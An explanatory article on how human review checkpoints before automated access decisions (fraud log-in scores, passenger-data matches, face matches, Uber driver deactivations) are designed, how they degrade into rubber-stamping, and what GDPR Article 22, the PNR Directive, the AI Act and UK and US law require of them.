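# Human review before an automated signal decides access: how checkpoints are designed, how they fail and how to show that they work

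## What is a human review checkpoint?

A human review checkpoint is a step in an automated process where a person must examine a case before an organisation refuses, suspends or ends someone's access to a place, an account or a service. Banks, shops, border agencies and employers use software that flags people as likely fraudsters, banned customers, watch-listed passengers or intruders with stolen passwords. The software handles far more cases than staff could review, but some of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The checkpoint is meant to find them before they lose anything, and it is sometimes required by law.

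Researchers usually treat such checkpoints as a form of human oversight of AI, though the software may be a set of rules with no AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or milder. A checkpoint fits what they call real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or change a single output before it does harm. They distinguish this from systemic oversight, which means watching many outputs together and retraining or redesigning the system, and compliance oversight, which means enforcing laws and contracts.

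### From a log-in to a decision

An online service can try to keep thieves out of its customers' accounts by calculating a risk score at each log-in. Its software compares the device, location and network address with the account's history. The score is a *signal*, meaning the output of an automated system about a person, account or device. A face match at a shop entrance is also a signal. Some automatic refusals involve no such assessment. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. People made that decision when they wrote the rule, and the software applies it.

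Most scores lead to no action. The service sets a threshold, and a signal that crosses it becomes an *alert*, which calls for action. Suppose a customer who has only logged in from Leeds logs in from Lisbon at midnight on a new phone. This could be a thief or the customer on holiday. If it is the customer, the alert is a *false alert*, meaning that the system flagged somebody it should not have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who watch a system for exceptions need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. A log-in score mostly measures how unusual a log-in is.

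The alert now reaches a *reviewer*, who confirms or rejects it. Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk, for example, advises administrators of Entra ID Protection, a product that rates log-ins and accounts by risk, to check the logs to see whether the application, device and location are normal for the user. An organisation can also keep a record of staff travel and compare the location with it. If the IP address belongs to the organisation's own VPN, a relay that can make a user seem to be somewhere else, the log-in is probably fine. The reviewer can also ask the user, though Microsoft warns that a thief may already control the user's email or chat.

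The review ends in an *access decision*, which grants, refuses, suspends or ends someone's use of something. Here the service either blocks the account or leaves it open. The *checkpoint* is the point where the reviewer must act before that decision takes effect. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that goes against the signal, such as leaving the account open despite the alert.

Microsoft's product offers more options. An administrator can confirm that an account is compromised, confirm that it is safe, or dismiss the risk. Dismissal is for cases where the detection was accurate but the activity was harmless, such as a security test the organisation commissioned. Confirming safety and dismissing the risk both leave the account open, but after a dismissal the software goes on evaluating similar activity as before, whereas after a confirmation of safety it relearns what is normal for that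 user. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a thief's log-in as safe may therefore also train the software to accept the thief's phone. Confirming a compromise immediately raises the risk level to high, and Microsoft also uses the feedback to make its detections more accurate.

### Two ways to be wrong

The service can shut out the rightful owner (a false positive) or let in a thief (a false negative). How serious each error is depends on the setting. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts a bank that flags a legitimate payment as fraud, which disrupts a customer's day, with a scan that misses a breast cancer, which can kill.

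Let *p* be the probability, given all the available evidence, that a log-in is a theft. Let *L* be the harm if a thief stays in and *W* the harm if the owner is shut out. Blocking does less expected harm when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *L*). If a service has only the score, it can only choose a threshold, and a higher one shuts out fewer owners but admits more thieves. A reviewer who learns that the customer flew to Lisbon yesterday can revise *p* for that customer, and information like this can reduce both errors at once. This is the main reason to expect a person to help, and it doesn't apply if the reviewer sees only the score.

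Reviewers see only the log-ins that trigger an alert, so a thief whose log-in scores below the threshold gets in without review. Review helps catch these thieves only indirectly, by weeding out false alerts so that the service can set a lower threshold and flag more log-ins. A lower threshold also makes the queue longer and adds more false alerts, which raises the risk of alert fatigue, the decline in attention when alerts are many and mostly false.

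### Four places to put the person

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several, including confirming a transaction, monitoring a stream and investigating an incident afterwards. Four arrangements matter for access decisions.

| Arrangement | What happens at the alert | If nobody reviews the case | Mandatory prior review? |
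|---|---|---|---|
| Review before any effect | The account stays open and the alert waits | No block | Yes |
| Hold, then review | Software restricts the account for the time being | Depends on the design: the hold lapses, continues or becomes a block | Of the final block, if only a person can impose it; never of the hold |
| Review only on appeal | Software blocks the account | The block stands | No |
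| Later checks of a sample | Software blocks the account | The block stands | No |

The last column applies a distinction that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw for human involvement in general. A required approval keeps the process from taking effect until somebody gives it, whereas a right of veto lets the process continue unless somebody intervenes. A veto window is therefore not mandatory review. If the service tells its reviewers that it will block the Lisbon log-in in thirty minutes unless they object, they have the alert in advance and the power to stop the block, but the block can still go through without anyone having looked. For Baum and Laux, it matters whether a person can act before the output takes effect, not how much time has passed. Reviewers who go through the night's alerts in one batch at nine in the morning are therefore doing prior review,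 provided the service has blocked nobody in the meantime.

Appeals and sampling clearly fail the test. An appeal helps only people who notice the block and have the energy to contest it. The ICO describes a bank whose algorithm decides on credit limits and whose staff look at a case only when the customer challenges the outcome, and it finds no meaningful human involvement in that process. It also rejects ad hoc spot checks, since some decisions will never receive one. The wording may change, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November 2026. The EDPS has the same objection to sampling, which looks at decisions after they have taken effect and can miss errors outside the sample. Sampling is still worth doing because it is a practical way to learn how often the blocks are wrong, but it doesn't help a customer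 who cannot get into an account today.

A *hold* is a temporary, reversible restriction that lasts until someone finishes the review. A person decides on the lasting block, but nobody decides on the hold itself, so whether this counts as "mandatory prior review" depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux make the general point that one person can be a gate for one decision and only a switch for another in the same system. The ICO says that an automated freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can itself be a significant decision. If a hold automatically becomes a block when the review queue overruns, neither decision has a gate.

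Placing a hold on an account before review can stop a thief from using it while the alert waits. Microsoft recommends containing the risk first, if possible by having the user reset their password, and then investigating further.

A person who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, yet provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view. Baum and Laux go further and reserve "human oversight" for a switch in the hands of someone prepared and able to use it, which they think may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That is plausible, but a switch only helps if somebody notices the error in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar trade-off. Approving each decision is the strongest control but the slowest, and under high volume it decays into rubber-stamping,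 which means approving what the system proposes without assessing it. Monitoring for exceptions is quicker but depends on vigilance, which also decays. A gate at least ensures that a person had a chance to stop a wrongful block.

### In the software or only on paper

At a *software-enforced* checkpoint, the system cannot block an account until it has recorded a decision from someone entitled to make it. At a *procedural* checkpoint, a manual requires staff to review each alert first, but the blocking command works even if they don't. Someone in a hurry can skip the review, and the account records may look the same either way.

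Microsoft has built an enforced checkpoint into the Identity Risk Management Agent, a preview feature of Entra. The AI agent investigates accounts that Entra has marked as at risk, summarizes the evidence and recommends an action. It cannot act on its own recommendation, because an administrator has to approve it. A Security Administrator can act on the agent's recommendations, while people with the Security Reader or Global Reader role can only view them.

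In other systems, human approval is a setting. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a product that removes malicious files from devices. It doesn't decide access to accounts, but the same mechanism can be used there. At one level of semi-automation, every action on a file is "pending" until somebody approves it, and the software treats the action as rejected after seven days without an answer. Under full automation, which Microsoft recommends, the software acts first and staff can undo the action later. Two organisations with the same product may therefore differ in whether they have a checkpoint, and the only way to tell is to look at the configuration. The expiry rule also matters, because if the software treated unanswered actions as approved, staff would only have seven days to veto an action that no longer needed their approval.

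An enforced checkpoint covers only the actions that pass through it. The Entra agent waits for approval, but an administrator can separately set a policy that automatically blocks every high-risk log-in. No one reviews the case before that policy locks a user out.

### What the reviewer needs

To reduce errors, a checkpoint has to give the reviewer information the system lacked, authority to say no, and time. Published lists of requirements differ slightly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about far larger risks, names usable evidence, time, authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, and calls approval without them largely formal. Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), require causal power, epistemic access (roughly, the means to know what is happening), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control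 and intentions depend more on the reviewer than on the checkpoint, although an employer who rewards only speed can undermine a reviewer's intentions.

Travel records, a list of VPN addresses or a phone call to the customer can give a reviewer information the score may have lacked. A clearer display of the score cannot. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight needs a capacity for judgement at least partly independent of the system, and Microsoft's agent shows how easily this independence can be lost. When an administrator approves an AI recommendation based on an AI-written summary, the process has an approval step, the right role and a record, but the administrator may have no independent information. Microsoft cautions that the summaries may be incomplete or incorrect. The EDPS regards a process as effectively automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because the system produced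 it.

A working "reject" button does not by itself give a reviewer authority. The EDPS notes that reviewers may avoid overriding the system because they fear the consequences for themselves if it later proves right. Gaube and colleagues warn of the worst case, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. In the EDPS's example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that an image shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. Reaching a customer in Lisbon by phone may take until morning, so someone must decide beforehand whether the account stays open until then.

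### Documented and evidenced checkpoints

A checkpoint is *documented* if a policy or flow chart describes it. An *evidenced* checkpoint has *operating evidence*, meaning records and test results gathered over a period that show reviews took place and caught errors. The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision, but a log of approvals alone proves only that someone clicked to approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions and the time they take, rather than only checking that an approval widget is present.

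## When does the law require a person to decide?

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough.

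### What Article 22 covers

The GDPR doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Ireland's Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. If that description were taken literally, a single click by an employee would be enough to avoid Article 22. The EDPS rejects that reading, as the previous section explained. When Uber drivers brought cases over deactivated accounts, Dutch judges had to decide how much human involvement was enough.

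The GDPR doesn't define "similarly significantly affects" either. Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, it matters whether a decision strongly affects someone's circumstances or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. A refused log-in that the customer in Lisbon can clear in two minutes with a code probably isn't significant enough, but losing a bank account for three weeks almost certainly is. A ban from one shop is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on whether another shop is nearby.

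Under three exceptions, an organisation may let software decide alone: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same minimum protections, so under all three exceptions human review happens on request instead of before the decision.

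The preamble also mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but this is not a general exemption for fraud. A service that blocks log-ins automatically, with significant effects, still needs a statute, a contract that makes this necessary, or consent. Most services would probably rely on the contract, but it is hard to argue that an automated decision was necessary if a reviewer could have handled the alert in time.

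In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this point in favour of organisations, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The EU had not adopted that change by September 2026, when Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* still listed Article 22 as in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came out of the same reform package, but it amends the EU's AI Act and its rules on aviation and machinery and does not change the GDPR.

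The GDPR allows fewer exceptions for automated decisions based on face matches. Biometric data used to identify someone belongs to its "special categories", and automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest; a contract isn't enough. People on a shop's ban list are unlikely to have consented, so a shop that wants software alone to turn people away at the door has a much harder case to make than a bank with a risk score.

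### When the score is already the decision

A company might hope to avoid Article 22 by selling only a score and leaving the decision to its customers. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, made this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

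According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap. SCHUFA would not have to give an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

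The ruling allows credit scoring only if the scoring company can rely on one of the three exceptions. A national law can provide one if it includes safeguards and respects the GDPR's general principles. The German court had serious doubts about Germany's provision, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The Court did not examine how bank employees handled applications after receiving a score. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the German court's question, and there is no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong". A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, points out that it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description to conclude that it could.

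Still, a person's sign-off at the end doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies. Suppose a vendor supplies the log-in score, and the bank's reviewers block nearly every customer whose score crosses the threshold. By the Court's reasoning, the vendor may be taking Article 22 decisions itself. If the reviewers instead check travel records and leave many of the flagged accounts open, the score no longer determines the result. The vendor's legal position therefore depends on how carefully the bank's reviewers work, which the vendor may be unable to see.

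The Court's test also depends on how much the score influences the decision, not on how accurate the score is. The vendor would be just as exposed legally if reviewers followed a score nearly every time because it was nearly always right. A low override rate (the share of reviewed alerts that reviewers override) is therefore a legal warning sign even where it isn't evidence of careless review.

### Air passengers: a checkpoint written into law

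Article 22 leaves organisations to work out what their reviewers should do. EU law on air passengers is much more specific. Airlines must send their booking data, called passenger name records (PNR), to a police unit in each country, the Passenger Information Unit. The data include names, itineraries, payment details and baggage. Software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects and with fixed criteria for suspicious travel. In a review of the system, the European Commission (2020) gave the example of passengers who choose a longer and more expensive route than a tourist or business traveller would.

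The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires the unit to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or border authorities. It also forbids those authorities to base a decision that seriously affects a passenger on the automated result alone.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) found nothing that made the directive invalid, but only because it read the directive narrowly. It observed that at least five out of six people whom the software had identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be incorrect matches. Whether such a system was suitable for its purpose, the Court reasoned, essentially depended on the human check working properly. It therefore spelled out what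 the check must involve:

- The unit needs clear, objective criteria for review, so that its staff treat similar cases alike. They must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken matches.
- Staff may pass on a match only if the review turns up grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime.
- The unit must document the reviews, so that it and others can verify that they were lawful.
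- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.
- Passengers must be able to understand how the matching criteria and the review criteria work, though not necessarily what they are, so that they can decide whether to go to court. A court that hears the case must be able to examine the grounds and the evidence.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. It might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review redundant. This condition applies to the software, but it exists partly so that the reviewer can check the reason for a flag.

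Even a confirmed match gives the authorities no new power to refuse entry. The Court noted that the assessment must not jeopardise the right of entry of people with free movement rights in the EU.

Few checkpoints have published figures from before and after review. This one has.

| Where and when | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
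| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2022 | 441,608 database hits | 87,845 hits | 80% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 59% |

The EU percentages come from the European Commission's review, which the Court cited. They support "at least five out of six" (83%) for 2018 but fall slightly short of it for 2019. The German figures for 2022 come from a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. Those for 2025 come from the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The 2022 figures count hits, while the 2025 figures count cases, which can each contain several hits, so the fall from 80% to 59% doesn't prove that the software improved.

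Some discarded matches are false alerts, such as when a passenger has the same name as a wanted person. In other cases the software may have found the right person, but for an offence outside the directive, and some countries tell their units not to forward those matches. The Bundestag paper treats every forwarded match as a true positive, although it is certain only that a reviewer agreed with the software.

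In Germany in 2025, officers met the passenger, confirmed that this was the person sought and took action in 12,819 cases. Of these, 1,556 were arrests and only 458 were refusals of entry. Dividing 12,819 by 100,406 would not give the precision of the reviewed matches, because more than 76,000 of the transmissions concerned wanted objects, and the government has no figures on what came of them. The figures also do not show how many dangerous passengers the reviewers wrongly cleared.

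They do show that the reviewers often disagreed with the software, which makes rubber-stamping unlikely. The workload may help explain this. The German unit has 100 posts, all filled. If all 100 employees only reviewed cases, each would handle about eleven per working day. The real figure must be higher because the unit also answers thousands of search requests from other authorities, but it is probably still low enough for reviewers to read each file.

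### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

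Many access decisions fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly leaves out AI that detects financial fraud, so Article 22 of the GDPR is usually the more important rule for a bank's fraud alerts. Article 14 of the Act generally doesn't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect.

The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. In the wording reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a compliance firm, the user may take "no action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the Act's preamble, the system's operator can be one of them, and it may be enough for the system to log the two confirmations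 automatically.

On this point the rule is stricter than Article 22, which applies only to decisions with significant effects and so may not cover a short hold. "No action" has no such limit, and keeping a gate shut while staff look at the match would seem to be an action already. Whether a second reviewer catches more errors depends on how the review is designed, and "separately" can mean little if the second person sees the first one's answer.

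The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. This exception covers many of the places where a mistaken match can do the most harm. Some human judgement is still required, because other provisions of the Act forbid the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote face match.

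One-to-one checks are outside the rule for everyone. At an automatic passport gate, the software compares the traveller's face with the picture in the passport, which the Act calls verification. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes a definition of remote identification as identifying people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database.

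The risk of a false match also supports the distinction, because it grows with the number of faces on the list. Let *f* be the probability that the software wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number of faces on the list. If the comparisons are independent, an innocent passer-by triggers at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. With *f* at 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 faces on the list, about one innocent passer-by in a hundred sets off an alert. At the passport gate *N* is 1, and the usual error is a failure to recognise the rightful holder, who can then walk over to a staffed desk.

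The Act's line doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, though. The European Commission's help site for the AI Act gives the example of a stadium entrance camera that is used to identify banned fans and directly controls access. The site treats this system as out of scope because visitors must actively step in front of the camera, so the identification isn't remote. Yet the software still compares each visitor with a whole list, and stepping up to the camera doesn't reduce the risk of a false match. If the Commission's reading holds, a venue could avoid the two-person rule by moving its camera from the ceiling to the turnstile. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions from biometric data would still apply.

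None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The postponement entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Until December 2027, a shop that has two employees check each face match does so by choice or because a regulator has pressed it to.

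### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act states explicitly a standard that EU regulators had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The government can issue regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

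The UK test is clearer than the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences. An organisation that fails the EU test must find an exception or stop, while one that fails the UK test may usually carry on if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For most significant decisions, UK law therefore now requires human review on request, not before the decision is made.

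Two restrictions that affect access decisions remain. Automated decisions based on special category data, which include face matches, still need explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. An organisation also cannot let software decide alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes such as crime prevention. A retailer or payment company that justifies its fraud screening on this ground must therefore involve a person in the decision, but one that relies on ordinary legitimate interests does not have to.

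The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. Credit law instead provides remedies after a refusal. Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing, and consumers can dispute errors in their credit reports.

The Constitution guarantees due process in government decisions, but not in those of private banks or shops. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off someone's welfare benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. This test resembles the comparison of expected harms in the previous section, but adds the value of review.

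California comes closest to the European model. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will require businesses to offer an opt-out when technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about financial services, housing and employment. In some cases, a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer. To count as human involvement under the regulations, a person must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output together with other relevant information, which an employee who only confirms scores does not do.

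### Do these rules protect anyone?

Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found evidence suggesting that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it, and he would give the public a say in the outcome.

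The passenger case fits this objection closely. The Court of Justice let a system continue although at least five out of six of its matches were wrong. One of the Court's main reasons was the promise of human review, but it did not ask for evidence of how well the reviewers performed. Article 22 has a similar weakness. The right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision applies to automated decisions, so an organisation that adds a reviewer may have to explain less to the customer, even if the reviewer contributes little.

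A legal duty still gives people something to enforce. Without Article 22, OQ would have had little to set against SCHUFA's claim of trade secrecy, and the Court could not have stopped the two companies from each holding the other responsible. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, a regulator can act on it even when the people affected never learn why they were refused. Abolishing such rules wouldn't end the use of the algorithms, either. Green's proposal would be better than a review requirement alone where a legislature is willing to pass it, but it applies before a system is adopted, and someone already locked out needs a remedy now.

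The value of that remedy depends on how much the rule requires. A rule that requires only that a person be involved is easy to satisfy on paper, but the conditions for passenger data are harder to fake because a court can ask for the review criteria, the records and the grounds for suspicion. Even these conditions take effect slowly. Nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) still urged member states to amend their national laws as soon as possible.

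## When does a review count as more than a token?

Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence over it, the decision is still solely automated.

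The test is hard to check from outside. Almost any company can claim its reviewers are competent, thorough and free to disagree, and someone who has lost an account can't tell whether this is true. Uber drivers took the question to court in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters.

### Two reviewers and a protocol

Uber messaged four drivers to say it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final, and it ended their contracts. The drivers argued that software alone had made a decision that deprived them of a vital source of income, and that Uber had given them no chance to respond.

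Uber replied that people had made the decision. Its software, ERAF, first applied dozens of rules to detect various kinds of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols, which required employees to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's information to confirm or rule out fraud. If staff followed this requirement, they did much of what the guidelines ask for.

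The District Court of Amsterdam accepted Uber's account in 2021. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Some summaries of the appeal confuse the two rulings and report that the appeal judges found meaningful human intervention in every case.

The appeal judges readily found that the other conditions of Article 22 were met. The drivers could no longer offer rides through the app, which affected them considerably, and the end of their contracts was a legal effect. Uber had also used the software's data to assess the drivers' reliability and behaviour, and had not sufficiently disputed that this was profiling. The case therefore depended on what the risk team had done.

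Uber said that its team in Kraków had manually investigated every case flagged for possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't explained how the employees influenced the decisions or, according to the trade site TaxiPoint, what their qualifications were. The judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. They also had no examples or figures for other cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

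The court's finding concerned Uber's proof and did not establish that the employees in Kraków had done nothing. They may well have studied each file with care. But only Uber could show what they had done, and it offered a description of the procedure they were supposed to follow. The judges wanted evidence of what staff had done about these three people, or at least of what they usually did.

The judgment on the four deactivated drivers (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) is easy to confuse with several similar rulings. In February 2021, a Dutch court told Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver because of solely automated decisions, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted at the time. The court gave that judgment by default, without hearing Uber, so it offers no guidance on how much review is enough. On 4 April 2023, the Court of Appeal also decided two parallel cases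 about requests for personal data, one by six Uber drivers and the other by three drivers for Ola, a rival company.

### What the interview changed

The fourth driver, whom the summaries call plaintiff 3, lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court found that this made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

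An interview is good evidence that a review is more than a token because it can supply facts that the software lacks. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking a long detour to inflate the fare. The driver may know that the police had closed a bridge, or that the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy. An employee who hears this explanation can check it and has a reason to depart from the signal. Without the interview, the employee may have only the trip data that triggered the alert.

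Still, the standard was low, because an interview can take place even if the interviewer has no power to keep the account open or has already decided to close it. If a court applied this standard mechanically, a company could meet it by arranging a five-minute call before every deactivation, with an interviewer who always confirms the software's result. Under the guidelines, that call would be a token gesture. In this case the driver did not contest Uber's statement, so the judges did not have to resolve a dispute about the quality of the interview.

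It is also unclear whether a review without an interview can ever be enough. BDK Advokati conclude from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to give their view before a decision based on automated processing. That goes further than Article 22, which gives people this right as a safeguard where one of the exceptions applies. The case better fits a narrower reading, in which contact with the driver was one way to prove a real review and Uber had offered no other. An employee who compares the detour with a road-closure notice and clears the driver without calling them has considered relevant data and changed the outcome. Uber would have needed to show the court cases like this.

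### The driver who got an interview got less explanation

The three successful drivers also won the right to information about how Uber had reached its decisions. Uber had refused, arguing that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, help fraudsters and benefit competitors. The court held that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary. Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregated level", which may still allow it to keep the exact rules secret.

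The fourth driver failed because the court held that the right covers only solely automated decisions with serious effects. A company that adds a real reviewer therefore has less to explain. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, Metikoš (2023) objects that the person affected also needs an explanation when software plays a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. The GDPR requires meaningful information "at least in those cases" of automated decision-making that fall under Article 22. The court read these words as setting a limit, but Metikoš argues that they can equally well be read as setting a minimum. Austria's data protection authority granted a request for information in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš admits that the provision is very unclear and that the Dutch court's reading is understandable, but prefers the Austrian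 one.

The Austrian reading has a practical advantage for reviews because drivers get an explanation of what the software measured. A driver can then point to the bridge closure, and it is easier to see whether the reviewer asked about anything beyond the score. Under the Dutch reading, a driver is entitled to information only after showing that the review was a token, even though that information might help to show it.

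The drivers did not get the explanation quickly after winning, either. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported them, reported in October 2023 that the district court had found that Uber had breached the April order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber would owe a further €4,000 for each additional day.

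### The fine for suspensions without a reviewer

In a simpler failure, software suspended and deactivated Uber drivers with no person involved. The Dutch data protection authority decided on 17 August 2026 to fine Uber €824,990,000 for this and confirmed the decision four days later, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

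The case began in France in 2020 with a complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) puts the number of drivers behind it at 171. The Dutch authority examined what Uber had done between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch, lists what the finding covers:

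- temporary deactivation of drivers whom the software suspected of fraud, for example by taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete
- temporary deactivation of drivers with low customer ratings
- permanent deactivation of drivers with low customer ratings

The list does not include permanent deactivation for fraud, the subject of the 2023 judgment. The authority also found that Uber had given drivers too little information. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 13, which covers the information that organisations must give people when they collect their data.

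The authority's treatment of temporary suspensions (holds, in the terms used for the Lisbon log-in) matters most for other organisations. In the authority's view, a hold can fall under Article 22 even if a person takes the lasting decision later, because of what the hold itself does to the driver. While an account is blocked, the driver can't accept rides and earns nothing. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that drivers lost their income "from one moment to the next" and that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. On this view, a review after the suspension protects the driver from permanently losing the account but can't make the suspension lawful.

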